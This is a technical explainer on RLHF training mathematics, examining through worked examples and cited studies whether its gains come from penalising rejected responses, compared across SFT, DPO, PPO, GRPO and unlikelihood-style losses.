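# Do the gains of RLHF come from negative supervision on rejected responses?

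## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A person typically sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, called the chosen response; the other is the rejected response. RLHF tends to give better results than imitating good examples alone, but it changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change causes the improvement. The language model receives evidence about bad responses as well as good ones, a second model learns to score text, and the language model trains on responses that it generated itself.

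One explanation for the gains of RLHF is that rejected responses teach the model what to avoid, while ordinary training only shows it what to write. The *RLHF Book*, an open textbook on the method, lists this negative feedback among the differences between RLHF and imitation, but also says that it is still hard to determine what RLHF gives a model.

### From a base model to a tuned one

The starting point is a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the *RLHF Book*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with dated news items and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind described below, answers in two sentences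 and stops.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, people write good responses to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. Annotators then compare responses the model has produced. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Comparison also yields more data. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical analysis of the method, notes that ranking N responses gives N(N−1)/2 pairs, while rating them separately would give only N numbers.

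These pairs train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a score. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the chosen response, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model until the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible.

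In the last stage, the language model is the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, which is how far its score is above or below a baseline such as the average for that prompt. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), PPO differs in practice from the simplest policy gradient by reusing the same responses for several updates and removing any benefit from changing a response's probability by more than a set factor, say 20 per cent.

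A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and a coefficient β sets its weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this constraint into its definition of RLHF, alongside the collection of preferences and the reward model. The reason for it is that annotators can judge only a tiny share of possible responses, so the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in its training data. If training runs to its optimum, the policy has a simple form:

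$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative from 2023, fits the policy directly to the preference pairs with a supervised loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The model therefore doesn't need to generate anything during training, as appliedAI's *Direct Preference Optimization* explains.

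### One preference pair on two routes

In an invented example of a preference pair, the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" The chosen response is that air scatters blue light more than red, and the rejected response is that the sky reflects the ocean.

RLHF uses the pair to train the reward model. Suppose the untrained reward model scores the chosen response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5. It gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−0.3), or about 43 per cent, and the update raises the first score and lowers the second. Suppose training ends with scores of 2 and −1, which puts the probability at 95 per cent. The pair is not used again when the policy is trained. Instead, the policy generates new answers to the same prompt, perhaps four of them with scores of 2.1, 1.4, −0.6 and −0.9. The average is 0.5, so the last two have negative advantages and become less likely, even though neither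 need contain the sentence about the ocean.

Under the formula for the optimum, with β at 1, a gap of 3 between the scores multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e³, or about 20. If the reference model was twice as likely to write the ocean answer as the scattering answer, the tuned policy is about ten times as likely to write the scattering answer. With β at 3, the multiplier falls to about 2.7.

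DPO trains the policy directly on the two responses. It uses the same logistic formula but replaces the reward model's score with an implicit reward, which is the scaled log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. DPO therefore acts directly on the probability of the ocean answer relative to the other answer's.

Both DPO and RLHF use the rejected response. RLHF's reward model needs it because the Bradley–Terry loss compares chosen responses with rejected ones, and a model trained only to raise the scores of chosen responses could succeed by scoring all text highly. DPO trains the policy directly on the compared responses, whereas RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model that then scores new text. Negative examples and the reward model are therefore in good part two uses of the same information, which complicates the common framing of them as rival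 explanations.

*Negative supervision* is any training signal that marks a response as one to avoid. A *negative gradient* is the part of an update that lowers the probability of a particular response. A method can have negative supervision without any negative gradient, and several of the disagreements below depend on that possibility.

### Goldberg's argument

Yoav Goldberg's April 2023 note, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is an influential early statement of the case for negative feedback. Goldberg, a computer scientist, had wondered why anyone would use reinforcement learning, which is expensive and unstable, when imitating human answers seemed to work well. He considers three reasons and gives them very different weights.

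The most familiar reason is that a question has many good answers, but supervised training penalises every departure from the one the annotator wrote. Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but weak, because supervised training works well in practice.

His next reason is that demonstrations give the learner no negative feedback and show it only what is right. A careless or hostile teacher can leave out the examples that matter and let the learner learn a wrong rule. A learner that proposes its own answers and is told whether they are correct cannot be misled in this way, as long as the teacher answers truthfully.

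Learning theory gives this claim some support. Suppose the true rule is "multiples of four" and the learner has guessed "even numbers". Every correct example (4, 8, 12) also fits the wrong guess, so correct examples alone can never refute it, but a single label marking 6 as wrong would. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts E. M. Gold's 1967 result that, for certain collections of languages, no algorithm can identify the right language from positive examples alone, although an algorithm with negative examples can. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to language models in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They prove that, for a detector that sees only true statements, deciding whether a model ever produces false ones is as hard as Gold's problem, while a detector that also sees labelled false statements can always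 decide this in their setting. They present this as theoretical support for RLHF.

This support is narrow. In the same family of models, an algorithm can generate new correct statements from positive examples alone, as Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan. Negative examples are necessary there only for judging whether statements are correct, which is the reward model's job. The theorems also concern the limit of unlimited data, with no prompts and no prior knowledge, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on much of the internet.

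Goldberg puts most weight on a third argument, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It applies to questions that the model must answer from facts it has already learned, as opposed to tasks like summarising a supplied text or writing a story. When an annotator writes a correct answer to such a question and the model already has the fact, training strengthens a useful habit of retrieving it. If the model lacks the fact, training at best makes it memorise one answer, and at worst teaches it the general habit of answering confidently without any basis. Annotators cannot tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned. In an example from Schulman reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, a model whose training text never mentioned the Han Solo spin-off film is trained on the correct answer, "Solo", and so learns to answer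 even when it lacks the fact.

Goldberg argues that scoring the model's own answers avoids the problem, since invented answers will usually be wrong and will score badly over time. He admits that if a model never writes "I don't know", the scorer has no such answers to reward, so some supervised training on them may have to come first. The scores also need careful setting (high for correct answers, middling to low for abstention, strongly negative for errors) to keep the model from abstaining too often. Schulman saw another obstacle in the reward model of the time, which ranked two answers without measuring how much better or more accurate one was.

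Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the premise about supervised training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took PaLM 2-S, a 2023 Google base model, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it across ten prompts, taking 16 random samples and one most-likely answer for each prompt. They then varied the share of unknown facts in fine-tuning sets of fixed size. Training on unknown facts alone and stopping at the best point gave 37.5 per cent accuracy on test questions; continuing until the model had fitted every example cut this to 25.8 per cent. On test facts the base model had reliably known, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. So the harm Goldberg feared is real, but in this experiment it appeared mostly with long training. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. The experiment covered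 only one model and one type of short factual question, though *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists several later studies with similar findings.

The same experiment casts doubt on Goldberg's conclusion that only reinforcement learning will work. Gekhman and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a set where half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent and stayed there under long training. However, the model answered only 58.7 per cent of questions, so it got about 36 per cent of all questions right, fewer than before. The method also relied on sampling the model to identify the unknown facts. This is a form of negative supervision, but it works through the choice of training data and uses no negative gradient.

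Goldberg's note cannot settle which part of RLHF matters, nor was it meant to. He counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, whatever its mechanics. His main argument applies equally to a method that samples the model's own answers, throws away the wrong ones and trains on the rest. That method never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer, but as in RLHF, the model learns from answers it could already give.

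### The two updates side by side

Chaudhari and colleagues make the comparison with supervised training in mathematical form. Write π* for the demonstrator, often a human expert, and R for the reward. The two updates follow these gradients:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{Policy gradient:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

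The nabla term is the same in both equations and gives the direction that makes response y more probable. SFT weights this direction equally for every demonstration. The policy gradient multiplies it by the reward, so good, neutral and bad responses all shape the update. Subtracting a baseline turns rewards into advantages, which makes the weight on a below-average response negative. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the richer gradient leads to better generalisation and needs fewer samples. They argue this from the form of the equations and do not isolate the effect in an experiment.

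However, the equations differ in both the weight and the subscript on the expectation. The subscripts differ because SFT learns from the demonstrator's responses and the policy gradient learns from the model's own. Either difference could explain an improvement of RLHF over SFT. Chaudhari and colleagues remark in passing that supervised training could also use undesirable outputs, and *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning* (2025) later introduced a supervised loss that trains the model on its wrong answers as well as its right ones. On mathematics problems, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, this method beat training on right answers alone and matched or surpassed GRPO and DAPO, two leading reinforcement-learning algorithms. Negative feedback can therefore be used without reinforcement learning, at least where answers can be checked automatically.

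### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the gains of RLHF come from negative supervision on rejected responses could mean that this supervision is necessary for the gains, that it is sufficient for them, or that it contributes more than the other parts of RLHF. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

Any test has to hold three things fixed: the data (prompts, responses and judge), the number of updates, and the distance from the reference model. The number of updates matters because Gekhman and colleagues would have concluded that fine-tuning on unknown facts was harmless or very damaging depending on when they stopped training. Distance matters because moving the policy further from the reference model can by itself increase reward, and can also produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly. A fair comparison therefore matches the KL divergence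 or reports results across a range of it.

If negative supervision is necessary for RLHF's gains, removing it should remove most of them. The natural comparison is with best-of-N training, which lecture slides from McGill University describe. The model generates N answers, a scorer ranks them, and supervised training raises the probability of the top ones. Compared with a policy gradient that uses the same samples and scorer, this method removes the negative gradient and keeps most of the training setup the same. But if the scorer is a reward model, some negative supervision remains, because the reward model learned from rejected responses. A stricter test would also remove the reward model.

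Matching the data is hard, even in a fairly careful study such as *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which examines factual question answering. Its baseline that trains only on correct answers samples five responses per question, as its reinforcement-learning run does, and keeps one correct response at random. It skips questions with no correct response in that round, so the model learns nothing from questions it always fails. The study's DPO baseline uses the true answer as the chosen response and the most frequent error among 16 samples as the rejected one. A gap between these two baselines could reflect the rejected responses, but DPO also trains on true answers that the model might never have produced.

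If negatives are *sufficient*, a model trained only to avoid bad responses should get most of the gain. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, test this in mathematics by training separately on the signal that reinforces correct responses and the signal that penalises incorrect ones. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, defends a broader thesis of this kind for safety and factual accuracy, though not for helpfulness or tone. The starting model matters because lowering the probability of one response can only shift probability to others that were already fairly likely under the model. Results from mathematics also may not carry over to preference data, where a rejected response is only worse than its partner and may be quite good, rather than incorrect.

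The claim that negatives *contribute more* than the other parts is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to test. Testing it requires training runs that cover every combination of the negative gradient, the separate reward model and fresh samples, with everything else held fixed. Even then, the measured contribution of each part may depend on the order in which the parts are added. Suppose SFT scores 40 on some benchmark, adding negatives raises the score to 50, adding fresh samples instead raises it to 48, and adding both raises it to 52. Negatives add ten points if they are added first and four if they are added last. Either figure is a valid measurement, but one alone does not establish a ranking.

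## How does each method lower the probability of a rejected response?

A language model computes a score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The probabilities add up to one, so an update can make a rejected response less likely either by lowering its scores or by raising those of other responses. Training methods differ mostly in how strongly they lower the rejected response's scores and in what makes them stop.

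SFT only pushes up. For a prompt x and a chosen response y⁺, its loss and gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, π_θ(y | x) the probability the policy gives to response y, y_t the t-th token of the response, and y_{<t} the tokens before it. The formula does not include the rejected response. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, in the direction that makes the chosen response more likely.

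Changing the sign and swapping in the rejected response y⁻ gives the plainest possible negative gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{-} = \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{-} = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, this loss has two problems. It has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely, and it does not specify which response should replace the rejected one.

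### One step on four responses

A small example shows what these pushes do. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, each with its own logit that can move freely. The effect of each logit on each log probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_i}{\partial a_j} = \mathbf{1}[i=j] - \pi_j,$$

where a_j is the logit of response j, π_j is its probability, and the bracket equals 1 when i and j are the same response and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 1, raising response i adds 1 − π_i to its own logit and subtracts from every other logit an amount equal to that response's probability. Pushing response i down reverses all the signs. The table gives the probabilities after one such step.

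| Update | Chosen | Rejected | Another plausible response | Rare response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Push down the rejected response only | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.542 | 0.100 |
| Raise the chosen response only | 0.434 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.088 |
| Do both | 0.471 | 0.096 | 0.347 | 0.087 |

Pushing down the rejected response lowers its logit by 0.70 and raises the others by 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10. The rejected response's probability falls by 0.165. About 86 per cent of that goes to the other plausible response, which was already the most likely, and 13 per cent goes to the chosen one. The update contains no information about which alternative is good, so the largest gains go to whatever the model already favoured. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. If the other plausible response is worse than the rejected one, this step may have made the model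 worse.

SFT more than doubles the probability of the chosen response, and the probabilities of all the others fall because the total must equal one. The rejected response becomes 28 per cent less likely, although SFT doesn't target it. The other plausible response, which nobody judged to be bad, becomes 35 per cent less likely. SFT therefore lowers the probability of rejected responses only as a side effect of raising that of the chosen response.

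When an update both reinforces the chosen response and penalizes the rejected one, the chosen response's logit rises by 1, the rejected one's falls by 1, and the other two don't change because the side effects on them cancel. Those two responses each lose 13 per cent of their probability, but only because the sum of the exponentiated logits has grown. The odds of the chosen response over the rejected one go from 2:3 to almost 5:1.

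The downward push's share of the combined result depends on the measure. Pushing down adds 0.9 to the logarithm of those odds and raising adds 1.1, a nearly even split. Pushing down alone adds 0.022 to the probability of the chosen response, while raising alone adds 0.234.

In a real model, responses share parameters instead of each having a free logit, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probability of others with similar wording. Training on a preference pair can therefore even make the chosen response less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

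### Penalties on single tokens

An influential early method for suppressing unwanted text had nothing to do with human preferences. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always picked the most likely next token, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5 per cent in human text. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss at each token:

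$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(v^*) - \alpha \sum_{c\in C} \log\big(1-p(c)\big).$$

Here p(v) is the probability the model assigns to v as the next token, v\* is the token that actually comes next, C is a set of tokens to avoid, and α is the weight of the penalty. Welleck and colleagues needed no human labels because they filled C with tokens that had already appeared in the text, excluding the correct next token. In a further version, the model generated a continuation, and they penalized the tokens that were part of a repeated phrase.

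With a single token c to avoid, a step against the gradient changes the logit of each token i in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[i=v^*] - m_i\,p(i), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1+\alpha & \text{if } i=c,\\[2pt] 1-\alpha\,\dfrac{p(c)}{1-p(c)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When α is zero, training is the same as SFT. A positive α pushes the unwanted token down harder and weakens SFT's downward push on unrelated tokens. When α is 1, that push turns upward once the unwanted token's probability exceeds one half.

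The gradient of −log(1 − p) equals the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, so using −log(1 − p) instead of log p makes the penalty weaken as the unwanted token becomes less likely. This penalty suits single tokens, whose probabilities are often sizeable. The probability of a whole response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so the factor would be practically zero before training began.

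Unlikelihood training still doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, took a replacement from the model's own predictions. Their method trains on good examples with the SFT loss. For each token of a bad example, it samples an alternative from the k tokens that the model currently scores highest, leaving out the unwanted token, and adds α times the loss

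$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\big(1+\exp(s^- - s^+)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}}{\partial s^-} = w, \quad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}}{\partial s^+} = -w, \quad w = \frac{p^-}{p^-+p^+}.$$

In these formulas, s⁻ and p⁻ are the logit and probability of the unwanted token, and s⁺ and p⁺ are those of the alternative. Each step lowers s⁻ and raises s⁺ by the same amount, and the other logits don't change. The weight w is the unwanted token's share of the pair's combined probability, so the steps become small once the alternative is much more likely than the unwanted token.

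The method's weakness is that it can make the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one. This happens if we treat the four responses in the table as four tokens and the method samples the other plausible response as the alternative, which it does four times in seven. Then w is 0.43 and the new probabilities are 0.180, 0.176, 0.553 and 0.090. The model guesses the replacement itself, so the good examples in the training data have to correct its bad guesses.

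Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on models with 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters, to see whether it helped them avoid toxic replies, avoid contradictions and hold open-ended conversations. One round of training beat most alternatives, including unlikelihood training. They then generated new responses with the trained model, labelled these with a classifier trained on the original good and bad examples, and trained the model again, which improved the results further. This loop is close to RLHF because a learned classifier scores the model's own samples.

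### DPO and the version without its weight

DPO compares whole responses, and its loss follows from the formula for the policy at RLHF's optimum. Taking logarithms there and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, could therefore write the reward model's loss in terms of the policy alone:

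$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big], \qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-)-\hat r(x,y^+)\big).$$

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, σ is the logistic function, and β is the coefficient of RLHF's KL penalty. The term in square brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal weight, as in the last row of the table.

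The weight w scales DPO's update on each pair. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is one half. If the rejected response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the chosen one's, w is 0.88. If the chosen response's is 2 higher, w is 0.12. Badly ranked pairs therefore contribute much more to the update than well-ranked ones. On the four responses, with β at 1, the first DPO step is half the size of the combined step in the table and gives probabilities of 0.326, 0.180, 0.395 and 0.099.

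Whether a pair is "badly ranked" depends on the implicit reward, which measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's, not how likely the response is. At the start of training, every pair therefore has a weight of one half, even if its rejected response is a thousand times more likely than the chosen one.

The weight w also restrains the gap between the two responses' log ratios, rather than the fall in either response's probability. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, w drops to about 0.05 when the chosen response's log ratio is 30 higher than the rejected one's. A rejected response of 100 tokens can produce that gap if each of its tokens becomes 26 per cent less likely, even if the chosen response's probability doesn't change. DPO can therefore lower the probability of a rejected response very far before w becomes small.

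Rafailov and colleagues also tried the update without the weight. They call this baseline "unlikelihood", after the method of Welleck and colleagues. It maximises log π(y⁺ | x) and minimises log π(y⁻ | x), with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. It lacks the original method's factor p/(1 − p), which weakens the penalty as p falls.

On summarisation and dialogue, this baseline produced mostly meaningless text. One sample, meant to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues attributed the failure on these two tasks to minimising likelihood without constraint, and kept the baseline only for their simplest task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone.

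The logit formula shows how this can happen. As the rejected response's probability π approaches zero, 1 − π approaches 1, so the plain gradient still lowers that response's logit by almost a full unit at every step. The upward push on the chosen response, by contrast, weakens as that response becomes likely. The endless downward push does limited damage when there are only four free logits, but in a neural network it keeps changing parameters that all other text depends on.

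The baseline is informative but limited evidence about negative supervision. Rafailov and colleagues show sample outputs but no scores for these tasks, and their models had at most 6 billion parameters. Because w contains the reference model, removing w also removes the reference model from the update, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It does show that a negative gradient is not helpful in itself, since training on the same rejected responses improved the model or ruined it depending on the factor that multiplied their gradient.

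### REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Because policy-gradient methods train on fresh samples, the dataset's rejected response becomes less likely only if the policy happens to generate it and it scores badly, if similar responses score badly, or if other responses gain at its expense. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, samples N responses y₁ to y_N to a prompt and uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RF}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{RF}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x), \qquad A_i=R(x,y_i)-B.$$

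R is the score from a reward model or an automatic check, B is the baseline, and A_i is the advantage, which training treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The baseline determines which responses training pushes down in probability. If two responses scored 5 and 3 and B were zero, training would push both up. With B at their average of 4, it pushes down the response that scored 3.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compare preference-training methods in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They say that a method has a negative gradient if it explicitly multiplies the gradient of some response's likelihood by a negative coefficient. REINFORCE, PPO and DPO have negative gradients. SFT on chosen responses, best-of-N training and reward-weighted regression do not, because their coefficients, which may be small, are never negative. Reward-weighted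 regression trains on every sample, with a weight that grows exponentially with the sample's score.

PPO reuses each batch of responses, so it tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping, which uses this ratio to limit updates differently for tokens with positive and negative advantages. When a token's advantage is negative, clipping removes the gradient that lowers its probability once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, a token that started at 0.30 loses this gradient once its probability is below 0.24. If updates for other tokens have made the token more likely, clipping does not apply and the full gradient still lowers its probability.

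Clipping only loosely limits how far a token's probability can fall. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that it limits the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself, so updates for other tokens can still push a bad token past the boundary. The limit also resets with each batch, so ten batches that each cut a token's probability by 20 per cent lower it from 0.30 to about 0.03.

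*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's separately trained baseline network with the average score of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts this average from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose the model samples eight answers to a mathematics question, with a verifiable reward of 1 or 0. If two are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The same wrong answer is therefore pushed down more than four times as strongly when the question is easy for the model.

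GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong answer only when another answer in the group scored higher. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) notes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because each answer's advantage depends on the other answers in the group.

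Two further details of GRPO change the size of the downward push. According to *DAPO* (2025), GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the push it would get in a wrong answer of 100. The other detail is a KL term inside the loss. Apart from the averaging, *DeepSeekMath* gives the number that multiplies each token's gradient as

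$$A + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right),$$

where the fraction compares the reference model's probability for the token with the policy's. Once a token has fallen below its reference probability, the KL term is positive and works against a negative advantage. With β at 0.1, a token with an advantage of −0.58 stops receiving a downward push at about a seventh of its reference probability. The failed baseline in the DPO experiments had no such counterweight.

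### Two samples and one preference pair

Policy gradients and DPO look like different kinds of training, but on a single pair they push in the same direction. Suppose REINFORCE samples two responses with different scores and uses the average score as its baseline. The advantages are then equal in size and opposite in sign, whatever the scores were. With scores of 5 and 3 they are +1 and −1, and the parameters move along

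$$\tfrac12\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

where y⁺ is now the better-scoring sample and y⁻ the other. DPO moves along the same bracket multiplied by βw. Both multipliers are positive, so the directions are identical and only the step length differs. The last row of the table is the result in either case, if the step is scaled to match.

Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, uses this to argue that DPO is a simple variant of REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. On this reading, w reduces the update on pairs that the policy already separates well, which makes it a softer form of PPO's clipping rather than a reward.

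The algebra is right for one pair, but w varies across the pairs in a batch, so the two estimators' summed updates can point in different directions. The estimators also differ in the source of their responses, which Cai overlooks in describing w as the only difference. REINFORCE samples responses from the current policy, while DPO takes them from a fixed dataset. Whether the contribution of negative examples is well defined depends on where the responses come from.

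### Why the negative share depends on the baseline

Suppose a policy generates its own answers to a question that has right and wrong answers. Training with a reward of +1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones has the same expected gradient as training with 0 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, even though the first seems to learn entirely from successes and the second entirely from failures.

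The reason is a short identity. Averaged over samples from the policy itself, the gradient of the log probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so no change in the parameters can raise them all. Now let c(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The run that penalises wrong answers has the expected gradient

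$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(1-c(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[c(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{=\,0},$$

and what remains is the expected gradient of the run that rewards right answers.

This holds for the four responses. Suppose only the chosen response is correct. If correct answers are rewarded, that happens on 20 per cent of samples, and the average change to the four logits is 0.2 × (0.8, −0.3, −0.4, −0.1) = (0.16, −0.06, −0.08, −0.02). If wrong answers are penalised instead, the penalty falls on the rejected response in 30 per cent of samples, the other plausible one in 40 per cent and the rare one in 10 per cent. The average change to the logits is the same.

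The rewards in the two runs differ only by a constant, which amounts to a difference in baseline. The update comes entirely from right answers when the baseline is 0 and entirely from wrong answers when it is 1. If the baseline is the average score of 0.2, right answers have an advantage of 0.8 on a fifth of the samples and wrong answers have −0.2 on the other four fifths, so both groups have a total weight of 0.16. With the average score as the baseline, the two weights are equal at any success rate.

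For fresh samples, the baseline changes how much of the update comes from negative examples but does not change the expected update. By Tajwar and colleagues' definition, REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline has no negative gradient, yet its expected update is the same as that of a version with only negative gradients. Wang and colleagues split PPO's loss into a part with positive advantages and a part with negative ones. This is a legitimate way to study a given training run, but a different baseline would divide the examples differently.

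Best-of-N training and similar methods keep good samples and discard bad ones. If such a method samples from the current policy, keeps the right answers and takes one step on them, its expected update on a given question has the same direction as the full policy gradient. Discarding the wrong answers removes the negative gradient but doesn't change the expected direction.

Real training departs from this in several ways. These departures must account for any practical difference between rewarding successes and penalising failures, including the surprisingly good results that Zhu and colleagues report for penalties alone.

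The most basic departure is that training uses finite samples. If a model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct answer 92 per cent of the time. The model then learns nothing from that group under a method that only rewards successes, while a method that penalises failures without a group baseline pushes down the probability of all eight attempts.

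The updates also differ in how noisy they are. In the four-response example, the variance of a one-sample update (its average squared distance from the expected update) is 0.144 when training only rewards the right answer, 0.484 when it only penalises the wrong ones, and 0.100 when the average score is the baseline. If the chosen response were the only wrong answer, the first two figures would swap. Less noise allows larger steps, so the baseline matters in practice even though it doesn't change the expected update.

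Clipping also breaks the identity. It stops upward pushes on a probability at one boundary and downward pushes at another, so the two runs no longer match once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the batch. Reusing samples has a similar effect in methods that train repeatedly on the kept responses, because after the first step those responses no longer come from the current policy. PPO's probability ratio corrects for this, so the identity would still hold in PPO without clipping.

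Normalisation has mixed effects. Subtracting a group average that includes the response's own score only shrinks the expected update, by one eighth for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. GRPO's averaging over tokens has a larger effect because it multiplies each response's gradient by a factor that depends on the response's length. The average of these rescaled gradients is generally not zero, so the choice between rewarding and penalising then affects the direction of the update.

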